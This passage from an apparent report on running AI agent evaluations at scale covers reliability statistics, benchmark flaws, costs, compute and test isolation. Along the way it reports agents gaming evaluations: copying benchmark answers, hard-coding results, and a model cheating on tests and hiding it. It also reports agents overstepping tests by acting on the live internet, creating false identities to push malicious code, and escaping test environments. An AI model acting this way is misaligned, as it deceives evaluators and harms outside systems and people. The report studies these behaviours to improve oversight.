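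The 25 per cent is well above the 1.7 per cent in the table because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent always completes a quarter of the tasks and completes each of the others 47 per cent of the time. Its average success rate on one run is about 60 per cent. It almost never completes a given harder task in all eight runs, but it always does so for the easy quarter. An evaluator should therefore calculate pass^*k* for each task and then take the average, because applying the formula to the overall success rate makes the agent look much less reliable than it is.

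Small samples cause a milder error in the other direction, because cubing the observed success rate overestimates, on average, the chance of three successes in a row. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, cubing 0.8 gives 51 per cent. A better method is to calculate the share of all possible sets of three runs that contain only successes. Here that is 56 of 120 sets, or 47 per cent. Both methods assume that the runs are independent. If a server fault ruins all of Tuesday's runs, 10 runs on Tuesday are not much more informative than one.

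### Whether newer agents are more reliable

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether reliability had improved along with capability. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general research tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and altered details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

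The consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. The score is designed to measure only how predictable an agent's results are, regardless of how good they are. With five runs per task, it is slightly too high, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score about 0.2 on average rather than 0.

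Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even recent models often failed tasks they had completed in other runs. Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools and altered data formats well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, though the effect varied greatly between models.

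The safety results were better. Recent models broke the τ-bench rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would worry the shop most. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide catastrophic damage by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

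An agent that overreaches in the same way every time could still score well on consistency. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold might have given different results. Its methods would require a lot of runs in a large programme. If an evaluator ran each task five times, tried five rewordings, and added one run with broken tools and one with altered data, each task would take 12 runs. The reference programme's 300 runs per agent would then cover 25 tasks.

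### Problems that evaluators found by reading transcripts

An agent can get the right result in the wrong way, and a score based on the result won't show it. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, software in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that the researchers describe. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and manually checked a sample of what it flagged.

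In eight cases on AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the web, an agent looked up the benchmark's own answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, or in a paper on arXiv. Eight is a small number, but any score that counts these cases as successes is wrong. On two scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their programs to satisfy the automatic checks, without doing the calculation.

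Some agents have made harmful mistakes, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card, that scored no worse than harmless ones. Web benchmarks generally give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card number while failing the task, so two agents with the same accuracy can carry very different risks. A programme that tests for autonomy risk would have to score damage separately from success.

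The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests themselves. A scaffold supplied with the official version of τ-bench included real test questions in the worked examples it showed the model. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. In about 40 per cent of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to write something and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked as a wrong answer.

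The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates will have changed. Badly designed scoring can mislead evaluators however strong the model is. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench. In some of those tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. The grader checks the final state of the database, so an agent that does nothing passes these tasks. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

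Running a test on an agent that does nothing is an easy way to check the test, and every large programme should do it. This check is especially important for autonomy tests because an agent that never acts will never exceed its scope, make an irreversible payment or continue after being told to stop. The evaluator therefore has to record whether the agent did its job as well as whether it did any harm.

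Cheating can make even a well-designed test hard to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. The set contains more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR usually summarises such results as a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test set-up, found answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done.

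The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. R&D World, a technology magazine, gives the three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. Discarding the runs did not solve the problem, because it removed data on several of the longest tasks, which contribute most to a strong model's estimate. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, although the post was unflattering to the company.

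In an autonomy test, the cheating is itself a finding. An agent that extracts a hidden solution has gone beyond what its task allowed, and one that hides the evidence has misreported what it did. An evaluator measuring capability may reasonably want to remove these runs, but one measuring propensity needs to count them. METR's rate includes only detected cheating, so the true rate may be higher.

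### The joint testing exercise

Government institutes have also studied how the design of an agent test affects its result. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third joint exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. They focused more on how to test agents than on ranking the models, which the report does not name.

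Singapore led one part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models a simple scaffold, a choice of simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden malicious instructions. The third group, which is closest to autonomy risk, involved no attacker but could easily go wrong. For example, a user might ask the agent to publish some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. To pass, the agent had to leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

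In the agent tests, human reviewers passed the larger model on about 46 per cent of tasks, averaged across languages, and the smaller one on about 23 per cent. In an earlier exercise with conversational tests, some groups of tasks had pass rates of about 99 per cent, and even the lowest-scoring category had a higher pass rate than the best agent result. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe, but note that the two exercises used different models and subjects.

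The scoring rules also explain some of the low pass rates. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and on some tasks it failed if it could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of harmless tasks. A low pass rate therefore reflects both dangerous behaviour and incompetence. Each model attempted each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so most differences between languages are too small to mean much.

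Agents sometimes passed safety tests only because they failed at the harmful task. Canadian reviewers found that agents often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly completed them in Farsi. The agents had more trouble with the translated tools in Farsi but were no more willing to refuse, and the reviewers expected them to become more dangerous in Farsi as their capabilities improved. An agent that tried to do harm and failed could succeed after the next model upgrade, so evaluators should record attempts as well as results.

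The UK's AI Security Institute led the other part of the exercise, on cyber security. The testers ran two models on Cybench, a set of 40 difficult hacking challenges, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. They ran each model ten times on each challenge, then changed one feature of the test at a time. On 57 per cent of the Intercode challenges, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 49 per cent. A single attempt at each challenge would have been misleading for about half the set.

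Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which supports running each task about five times. Because success at solving challenges was fairly common on Intercode, this finding doesn't show that five runs are enough to find rare behaviour. Doubling the limit on how much text each model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.

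Faults in the environment had a clearer effect. In one Intercode task, agents were instructed to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages suggested that such problems appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. Some of the tasks could still be solved another way, so better agents might have overcome the faults. An evaluator who doesn't check the transcripts could still mistake a typing error in the task for a limit on the agent's ability.

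The testers were surprised to find no significant effect in their statistical model from rewording the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, reports that earlier exercises had found large effects from small changes in method. The two results are compatible because removing the tool barely changed what the agent could access. When testers took away the tool for running Python programs, they left Python installed on the computer, and the agents ran it from the command line instead. On Intercode, this multiplied token use by 13 for one model and 120 for the other. A list of tools can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent can access.

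### Whether testing a few models would be enough

There is a good case for testing models rather than most of the agents built on them. The model chooses the actions, while the scaffold may do little more than pass requests to tools and return the results. Gu describes a sceptical view that most scaffolds amount to the same loop once the model is fixed. On this view, if training has left a model with a tendency to conceal its mistakes, every agent built on it should have that tendency. The model also limits what its agents can do. If it cannot break into a server with the best scaffold and tools an expert can provide, a refund agent built on it is unlikely to do so.

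Testing only the models would greatly reduce the work, because a few model families underlie most of the prominent agents. If the reference programme's 30,000 agents ran on 50 models, evaluators could run each model 180,000 times instead of running each agent 300 times, and could look for behaviour that 300 runs would almost certainly miss. The joint exercise also supports this approach, because it found that small changes to prompts and tools made no significant difference.

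Larger changes to the scaffold can greatly affect how a model performs. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving conduct rules for banks. Each model worked in five scaffolds, which differed in features such as whether the model had to search for the rules and whether a reviewer checked its work. With the reviewer, qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly and was the most compliant of the four. It made about 18 more mistakes when it had to search for the rules, which lowered its score to 82.1 per cent and made it the least compliant.

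Another model in the study, deepseek-v4.1-flash, showed no detectable difference between scaffolds. Across all four models, the averages for the five scaffolds ranged only from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent. Statistical evidence suggested, but not conclusively, that scaffolds affected some models more than others. The typical effect was arguably small, but an evaluator would have had to test several scaffolds to learn which model was the sensitive one.

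The differences can be much larger under attack. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models with harmful requests, first directly and then through scaffolds designed for scientific work. In one test, an automated attacker adapted its requests to overcome refusals. It succeeded on 2 per cent of requests when GPT-5.5 had no scaffold and on 38 to 60 per cent when it had one. For GPT-6-Luna, a newer model, the success rate rose from 2 per cent to between 8 and 30 per cent. With other kinds of request, some scaffolds made little difference or made harmful answers less common. These tests concern misuse rather than autonomy, but they show that a model may stop refusing harmful requests once it is part of an agent.

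Scaffolds can also reduce risk. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a project by Rosser and Foerster that searched automatically for safer arrangements of several agents and improved a measure of safety by 79.4 per cent. It also cites Yin and colleagues, who studied agents that control physical or simulated bodies on 750 tasks and found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. Researchers can seldom say which part of a scaffold is responsible for an effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* notes that each scaffold in its own experiment came with different internal prompts, so a measured effect can be attributed only to the scaffold as a whole.

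The case for testing only models is therefore strong for some risks and weak for others:

| Risk | How far a result for the model applies to its agents |
|---|---|
| Skills that could do harm, such as finding flaws in software | Mostly. An agent with suitable tools may be able to use any skill found in its model. Failing to find a skill is reassuring only if evaluators tried strong scaffolds and generous tools. |
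| Common errors, such as getting amounts of money wrong | Partly. The tendency comes with the model, but a scaffold can catch errors with a calculator or a reviewer. |
| Exceeding the assigned scope or acting without approval | Weakly. The behaviour also depends on the operator's instructions, the tools and the pressure of the task. |
| Continuing after an order to stop | Weakly if the model has to obey the order, and hardly at all if the scaffold ends the run itself. |
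| The size of the possible loss | Not at all. It depends on the agent's permissions and on how many instances are running. |

Evaluators can infer more about agents from a model's bad test results than from its good ones. If a model conceals its mistakes in many different scaffolds, they have reason to suspect every agent built on it. But good behavior in a few scaffolds doesn't rule out bad behavior in an agent with different instructions or tools.

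## What the runs take: money, machines, staff and isolation

An evaluator who tests every agent, and not just the few models underneath, has to pay for every run. The yearly cost of a programme is:

total cost = (agents × runs per agent × cost per run) + building environments + reviewing results

The part in brackets grows with each run. The cost of environments depends mostly on how many different tools the agents use, and the cost of review depends mostly on how many transcripts a person needs to review.

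### The cost of a run

The best public cost figures for a large set of agent tests come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, which used an average of about 115,000 tokens each. At the resulting price of about $1.84 a run, the reference programme's 9 million runs would cost about $16.6 million a year, or about $550 per agent.

The average is a poor guide to what any particular agent would cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, gives the cost of taking one agent through all the tasks in a benchmark. For GAIA, the set of general research tasks, this ranged from $7.80 to $2,829. Dividing the totals for other benchmarks by their number of tasks gives a rough cost per run:

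| Task | Cost of one run | Cost of 9 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (τ-bench) | Under 1 cent to $3.60 | $56,000 to $32 million |
| Using websites (Online Mind2Web) | 2 cents to $5.37 | $150,000 to $48 million |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench Hard) | 4 cents to $11 | $400,000 to $102 million |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified Mini) | 8 cents to $32 | $720,000 to $288 million |
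| Rebuilding a machine-learning paper from scratch (PaperBench) | About $475 | $4.3 billion |

The refund agent's work is closest to the airline tasks. At those prices, 300 runs would cost about $2 with the cheapest configuration and about $1,080 with the most expensive. Much of the difference comes from the model. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

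Cost also depends on the scaffold. Exgentic, a project that spent $22,000 testing agent configurations, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, according to the Hugging Face article. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) cites a study in which the same model cost substantially different amounts in different scaffolds, even when its success rates were close. An operator can save money by switching to a cheaper scaffold, but an evaluator who did so would be testing a different agent.

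The operator's instructions can affect the cost of testing an agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied five parts of a coding agent's configuration over more than 18,000 runs. Giving the agent more information about its task improved its performance more than extra time or a larger model did, and made it cheaper to run. An agent with vague instructions may therefore cost more to test, and the evaluator has to leave them vague to learn how the agent behaves in use.

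HAL's average also leaves out some very expensive runs. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. Even a small share of expensive runs can take up most of a budget. If 95 per cent of runs cost $1 and 5 per cent cost $60, the average is $3.95, and the expensive runs account for about three-quarters of the total.

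Most of HAL's results come from a single attempt at each task. The Hugging Face article estimates that eight attempts at each would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The reference programme fixes the number of runs, so repeating tasks would reduce the number of tasks it covers rather than increase its budget. With eight attempts per task, 300 runs cover only 37 tasks. Running fewer tasks can also save money, though much less than in static tests.

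Simulated users add little to the cost of a run. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) estimates that the simulated users and record-keeping in its framework add well under 1 per cent to the cost of testing an agent built on a top model, because a cheaper model can play the user. Grading can add much more. In PaperBench, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 used about $400 of model calls per paper. Grading the result cost $66 with a small model and would have cost about $830 with o1.

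### Dearer runs and changing prices

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, published the results of hacking tests that gave agents unusually large budgets for longer runs. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, and a few challenges cost nearly $100 a run.

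The reference programme would cost $90 million a year at $10 a run and $180 million at $20. But few agents need such demanding tests. If 5 per cent of the agents had $10 runs and the rest had $1.84 runs, the total would be about $20 million a year.

Prices per token also change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80 per cent after its release. A similar fall across all models would reduce the programme's $16.6 million to $3.3 million. Cottier (2025) reports in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

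A testing programme would probably not save that much. The evaluator has to use whatever model the operator uses, and many operators will spend the savings on a stronger one. On Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the older Opus 4.1's score of 68 per cent on software faults, in the same scaffold, for $506 instead of $1,351. An operator who wanted a better score could have used Sonnet 4.5's high-reasoning setting, which scored 72 per cent for about a third of Opus 4.1's cost. Agents may also work for longer as their models improve, which would raise the cost of each run again.

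### How much an agent may spend on a task

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent can use in one run. This limit, called a token budget, affects the price of a test. It also affects the result, because an agent that reaches the limit fails the task, although it might have succeeded with more tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most advanced models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper.

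A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's data on cyber security and software engineering, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

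In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds four points, the next four points take another 10 million tokens, and the four after that take 20 million more.

Larger budgets help much less on some other kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. When a run grew long, their software replaced its earlier steps with a summary so that the model could continue.

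| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
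| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in software work were small partly because the budgets were already large. TerminalBench scores were still rising at 10 million tokens. The two largest gains varied widely between models. The experiment was more generous than most real work, because models could submit many answers, and in half the runs they learned whether each one was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it.

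AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written. The refund agent can check an order number but not whether a customer is telling the truth, so a larger budget would probably help it little. Extra effort can fail to help even on harder tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons between settings that made models reason for longer and settings that didn't.

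The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A test of whether an agent could break into a server needs a large budget, because stopping the agent early can hide the ability. A test of what the agent tends to do should normally use the limits in the operator's own scaffold. For example, a refund agent that stops after 20 replies will never use 50 million tokens. If the operator lets an agent work all night, the test has to include some very long runs, because the agent may try something forbidden only after permitted methods have failed for hours.

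Irregular proposes a measure that can help evaluators decide when to stop spending: "cost per success", the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent spends its full allowance on every attempt. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts with $2, each success costs $40. If it succeeds half the time with $10, each costs $20, and if it succeeds 60 per cent of the time with $60, each costs $100. The $10 allowance is the most economical of the three, although an evaluator worried about a very harmful skill might still pay for the $60 runs.

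Short runs can provide some of the information that a full evaluation does. According to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. At AISI's average of $10 per run, that would cost about $5,350 per agent, or $160 million for 30,000 agents. But 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. These short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would be able to do, and those tasks may include the dangerous ones.

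Cottier estimates that thorough testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, but notes that these capabilities soon become cheap for everyone, which is a reason to pay for at least some expensive runs. Even at the slowest price decline he reports, an attempt that costs $60 today would cost less than $7 in a year. A skill that seems too expensive to worry about during a test could therefore be affordable to most operators before the agent is tested again.

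### How many machines run at once

Money is only one limit on the size of a programme. Each run also occupies an environment until it ends, and the programme needs enough of them to keep up. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number in use:

number running at once = arrival rate × duration

If 60 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for ten minutes, an average of ten are inside. The reference programme would start about 24,700 runs a day, or 1,027 an hour:

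| Average length of a run | Environments running at once |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 34 |
| 30 minutes | 514 |
| 2 hours | About 2,050 |
| 8 hours | About 8,200 |

Researchers have already worked at the scale that half-hour runs would need. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines (separate simulated computers that share hardware), which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The reference programme would do as many runs as their whole project about every 21 hours. Eight-hour runs would need thousands of environments instead of hundreds.

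The duration has to include the time the harness takes to build a fresh environment and delete it afterwards. If this adds ten minutes to each half-hour run, the number of environments rises from 514 to 685. A few long runs also raise the number. If 5 per cent of runs last eight hours and the rest last half an hour, the programme needs about 900 environments.

These averages also depend on agents arriving steadily. A popular new model could lead thousands of operators to change their agents in the same month. If a third of the year's agents arrived within 30 days, the programme would need nearly 2,100 environments for half-hour runs. It could rent extra machines or make operators wait.

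Most environments can be ordinary computers because the model runs on the supplier's machines. Some tasks, such as training a small model, need a graphics processor in each environment. A modest one costs $1.50 an hour, according to the Hugging Face article. If every run needed one, that would add about $6.8 million a year for half-hour runs, or $108 million for eight-hour runs.

Model suppliers also limit how fast customers can send requests and how much they can spend. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month, even in its highest tier, and spending more required special approval. The reference programme would spend about $1.4 million a month across all suppliers, so it would need an agreement with each. Limits can also distort results. If a supplier refuses a request and the scaffold doesn't report the error, the harness records a failed task.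 In an autonomy test, the same fault could stop an agent from acting and so make it look well behaved.

### The work that automation leaves

Most of the staff time goes into getting an agent to work in the harness. Once it works, its three-hundredth run takes hardly more staff time than its first.

Someone first has to connect the agent to the harness. HAL makes this easier by requiring only a short piece of code that passes in a task and returns the agent's answer. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before HAL, and took hours afterwards. Some scaffolds still needed particular versions of other software, some worked only with certain models, and some failed without reporting an error. Kapoor and colleagues modified scaffolds to fix these problems. An autonomy evaluator would have to be more careful, because after a repair that changes how the agent behaves, they are no longer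 testing the original agent.

The evaluator then has to copy the agent's tools, which for the refund agent are a mailbox, an order database and a payment system. One imitation mailbox could be reused for thousands of agents, but a copy of a company's own stock system might be useful for only one. The copies have to enforce the same limits as the originals. If the real payment system rejects payments above £100 and the copy accepts them, the agent has more authority in the test than in real use.

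The total depends heavily on how much time each agent needs. The table assumes that a person works about 1,670 hours a year and costs $100 an hour:

| Staff time for each agent | Full-time staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | $3 million |
| 1 day (8 hours) | 144 | $24 million |
| 1 week (40 hours) | 720 | $120 million |

If each agent took a day of staff time, the staff would cost more than the $16.6 million for the runs. The programme could shift much of this work to operators by requiring them to supply each agent in a standard form, with a test copy of every tool. It would then have to check that the copies matched the real tools, since an operator might leave out the tool that causes trouble.

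Test environments that work at first can also break. During HAL's tests, OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models, and several scaffolds stopped working until someone changed their code. A fault in the software that recorded the runs took months to fix, even though the researchers had direct access to its engineers. The researchers had to discard faulty τ-bench runs that had cost $1,000. If one run in 100 broke and each failure took ten minutes to diagnose, the reference programme would need another nine full-time staff. One shared fault could cause thousands of failures at once, so the work would come in bursts.

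Graders also need repairs. On Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 77.8 to 95.5 per cent after people corrected the grading by hand. The project has since stopped adding models so that it can work on measuring reliability. Reading the runs that a grader flags would take more staff time.

### Why isolation matters more at volume

An isolated test is one in which nothing the agent does can affect real people or systems. A research group that carries out a few hundred runs can accept a small risk that isolation will fail. A programme with millions of runs can't accept the same risk per run. The chance that at least one run affects an outside system follows the same formula as pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs. If runs are independent, 9 million of them give:

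| Chance for each run | Expected cases in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 59% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.09 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.009 | 0.9% |

If each run had a one-in-a-million risk of an incident, a project with 300 runs would have a 0.03 per cent chance of one. The reference programme would average nine incidents a year. Keeping its yearly chance of an incident below 1 per cent would require a risk of about one in a billion per run, which is too low for any evaluator to confirm by counting failures.

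Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A harness copies the same environment many times, so one wrong network setting could expose 500 environments at once, and a million safe runs could follow. For the same average risk, failures that occur together make a year without incidents more likely but each incident much larger.

### The incidents of 2026

Several testers discovered in 2026 that agents had acted on real systems during cyber security tests. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's testers at AISI, is one of the most detailed accounts. It describes an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

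In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, which are on in the versions the public uses.

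Faults in the test also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the challenge by permitted means. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

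The 10 runs are about 8 per cent of the 122, but that rate would not apply to the reference programme. The tests used very capable models on hard hacking tasks with open internet access, whereas a refund agent in the programme would handle an ordinary customer's email with no internet access. One agent also took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The incident does show that a rare behaviour can appear within a few dozen runs when conditions favour it.

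Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes similar problems that a second tester reported on the same day as AISI's disclosure. OpenAI (2026) identifies the tester as Irregular, which had told the models that they had no internet access, although a mistake in the set-up had connected them. One target's invented name happened to match a real website, and a model attacked that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic reports a similar mistake in its own tests, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but Claude could reach the open internet.

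OpenAI has reported separately on an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face.

Agents in AISI's exercise also used each other's work. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A programme that runs hundreds of environments side by side therefore has to separate them from each other as well as from the internet.

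Agents at Meta and at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also escaped their test environments, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*. Security companies told Axios that such behaviour was not new. The head of one, Horizon3.ai, said his team had seen something similar in 2019. The security companies complained that the large AI companies had no internal controls that would have revealed the behaviour as it happened.

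### Halted tests and new safeguards

When AISI discovered the incident, it stopped all related evaluations and blocked its staff's access to the most capable models. Irregular paused its evaluations too. Both had to investigate what the agents had done and help notify the people affected. Anthropic hired METR to investigate its incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

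In a large programme, a two-week halt of this kind would delay about 1,150 agents and leave a backlog of 345,000 runs. If every environment shared the same network and settings, a fault in one would be a reason to stop them all. Dividing the machines into groups, each with its own network controls, would let the evaluator stop one group while the others continued.

Detection speed matters for the same reason. AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. In three days, the reference programme would start about 74,000 runs. The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI is now adding monitoring designed to follow an evaluation as it runs and to flag or block actions outside the test's scope. Such a monitor would need to be accurate, because if it wrongly stopped one run in 1,000, staff would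 have about 25 false alarms to examine every day.

AISI already controlled network access closely in its other evaluations and is now adding similar controls to its hacking tests. Staff have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI also checks that the instructions are correct and that an agent can complete the task by the intended route. It is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

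OpenAI announced a review of how outside organisations test its models. The review covers how testers identify high-risk evaluations and agree on their scope, when they may allow internet access or remove safeguards, how they handle passwords, and when they must stop a test. Irregular has added safeguards to its environment and is preparing guidance on containment for other testers.

Several of these measures follow the principle that "instruction is not containment", as Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance puts it in TechTarget's *AI agent security*. An evaluator who doesn't want an agent to use the internet should disconnect it rather than rely on instructions. This is simple for the refund agent, which needs only its imitation tools and a connection to its model. The harness can make that connection itself and keep the password out of the agent's reach.

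Isolation is harder for agents whose work depends on the internet. An evaluator could give a shopping agent saved copies of real websites, but the agent could then visit only the saved pages. Access to a short list of approved sites would be more realistic, but an agent that can post messages or place orders there can still affect real people. A programme could give most agents the saved copies and reserve live access for a few runs that staff watch as they happen. That would limit the risk, but the agents with the widest access in deployment would get the fewest realistic tests.

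## Coverage: how much of an agent's behaviour the tests reach

Coverage is the share of important situations and behaviours that a set of tests reaches. Testing an agent in isolation leaves out some of the situations it will meet at work, and a fixed number of runs leaves out many more. Coverage has three parts, and a programme can do well on one while neglecting the others.

Coverage of behaviours depends on what the graders look for. If the refund agent's graders check the ledger for overpayments but never compare the closing message with the transcript, an evaluator will learn nothing about misreporting from 300 runs. Coverage of situations depends on which requests arrive, which tools break and what customers claim during the tests. Coverage of rare events depends on chance, because the agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation. Given the same lie about the manager,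 it may refuse 499 times and pay on the 500th, so an evaluator who runs that task five times will probably see five refusals.

Li and colleagues plan their tests with a grid that crosses the five routes by which harm can enter an agent's work with seven kinds of harm, such as damaged files, leaked data and unauthorised payments. An evaluator can see which of the 35 cells have no tests. The grid is less helpful for deciding how many runs to give each cell because, as Li and colleagues warn, the cells are not equally common or feasible. If the reference programme spread its 300 runs evenly, each cell would get eight or nine.

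### What follows from 300 clean runs

The best result an agent can get is no failures at all. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so the evaluator can rule out every value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives:

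95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

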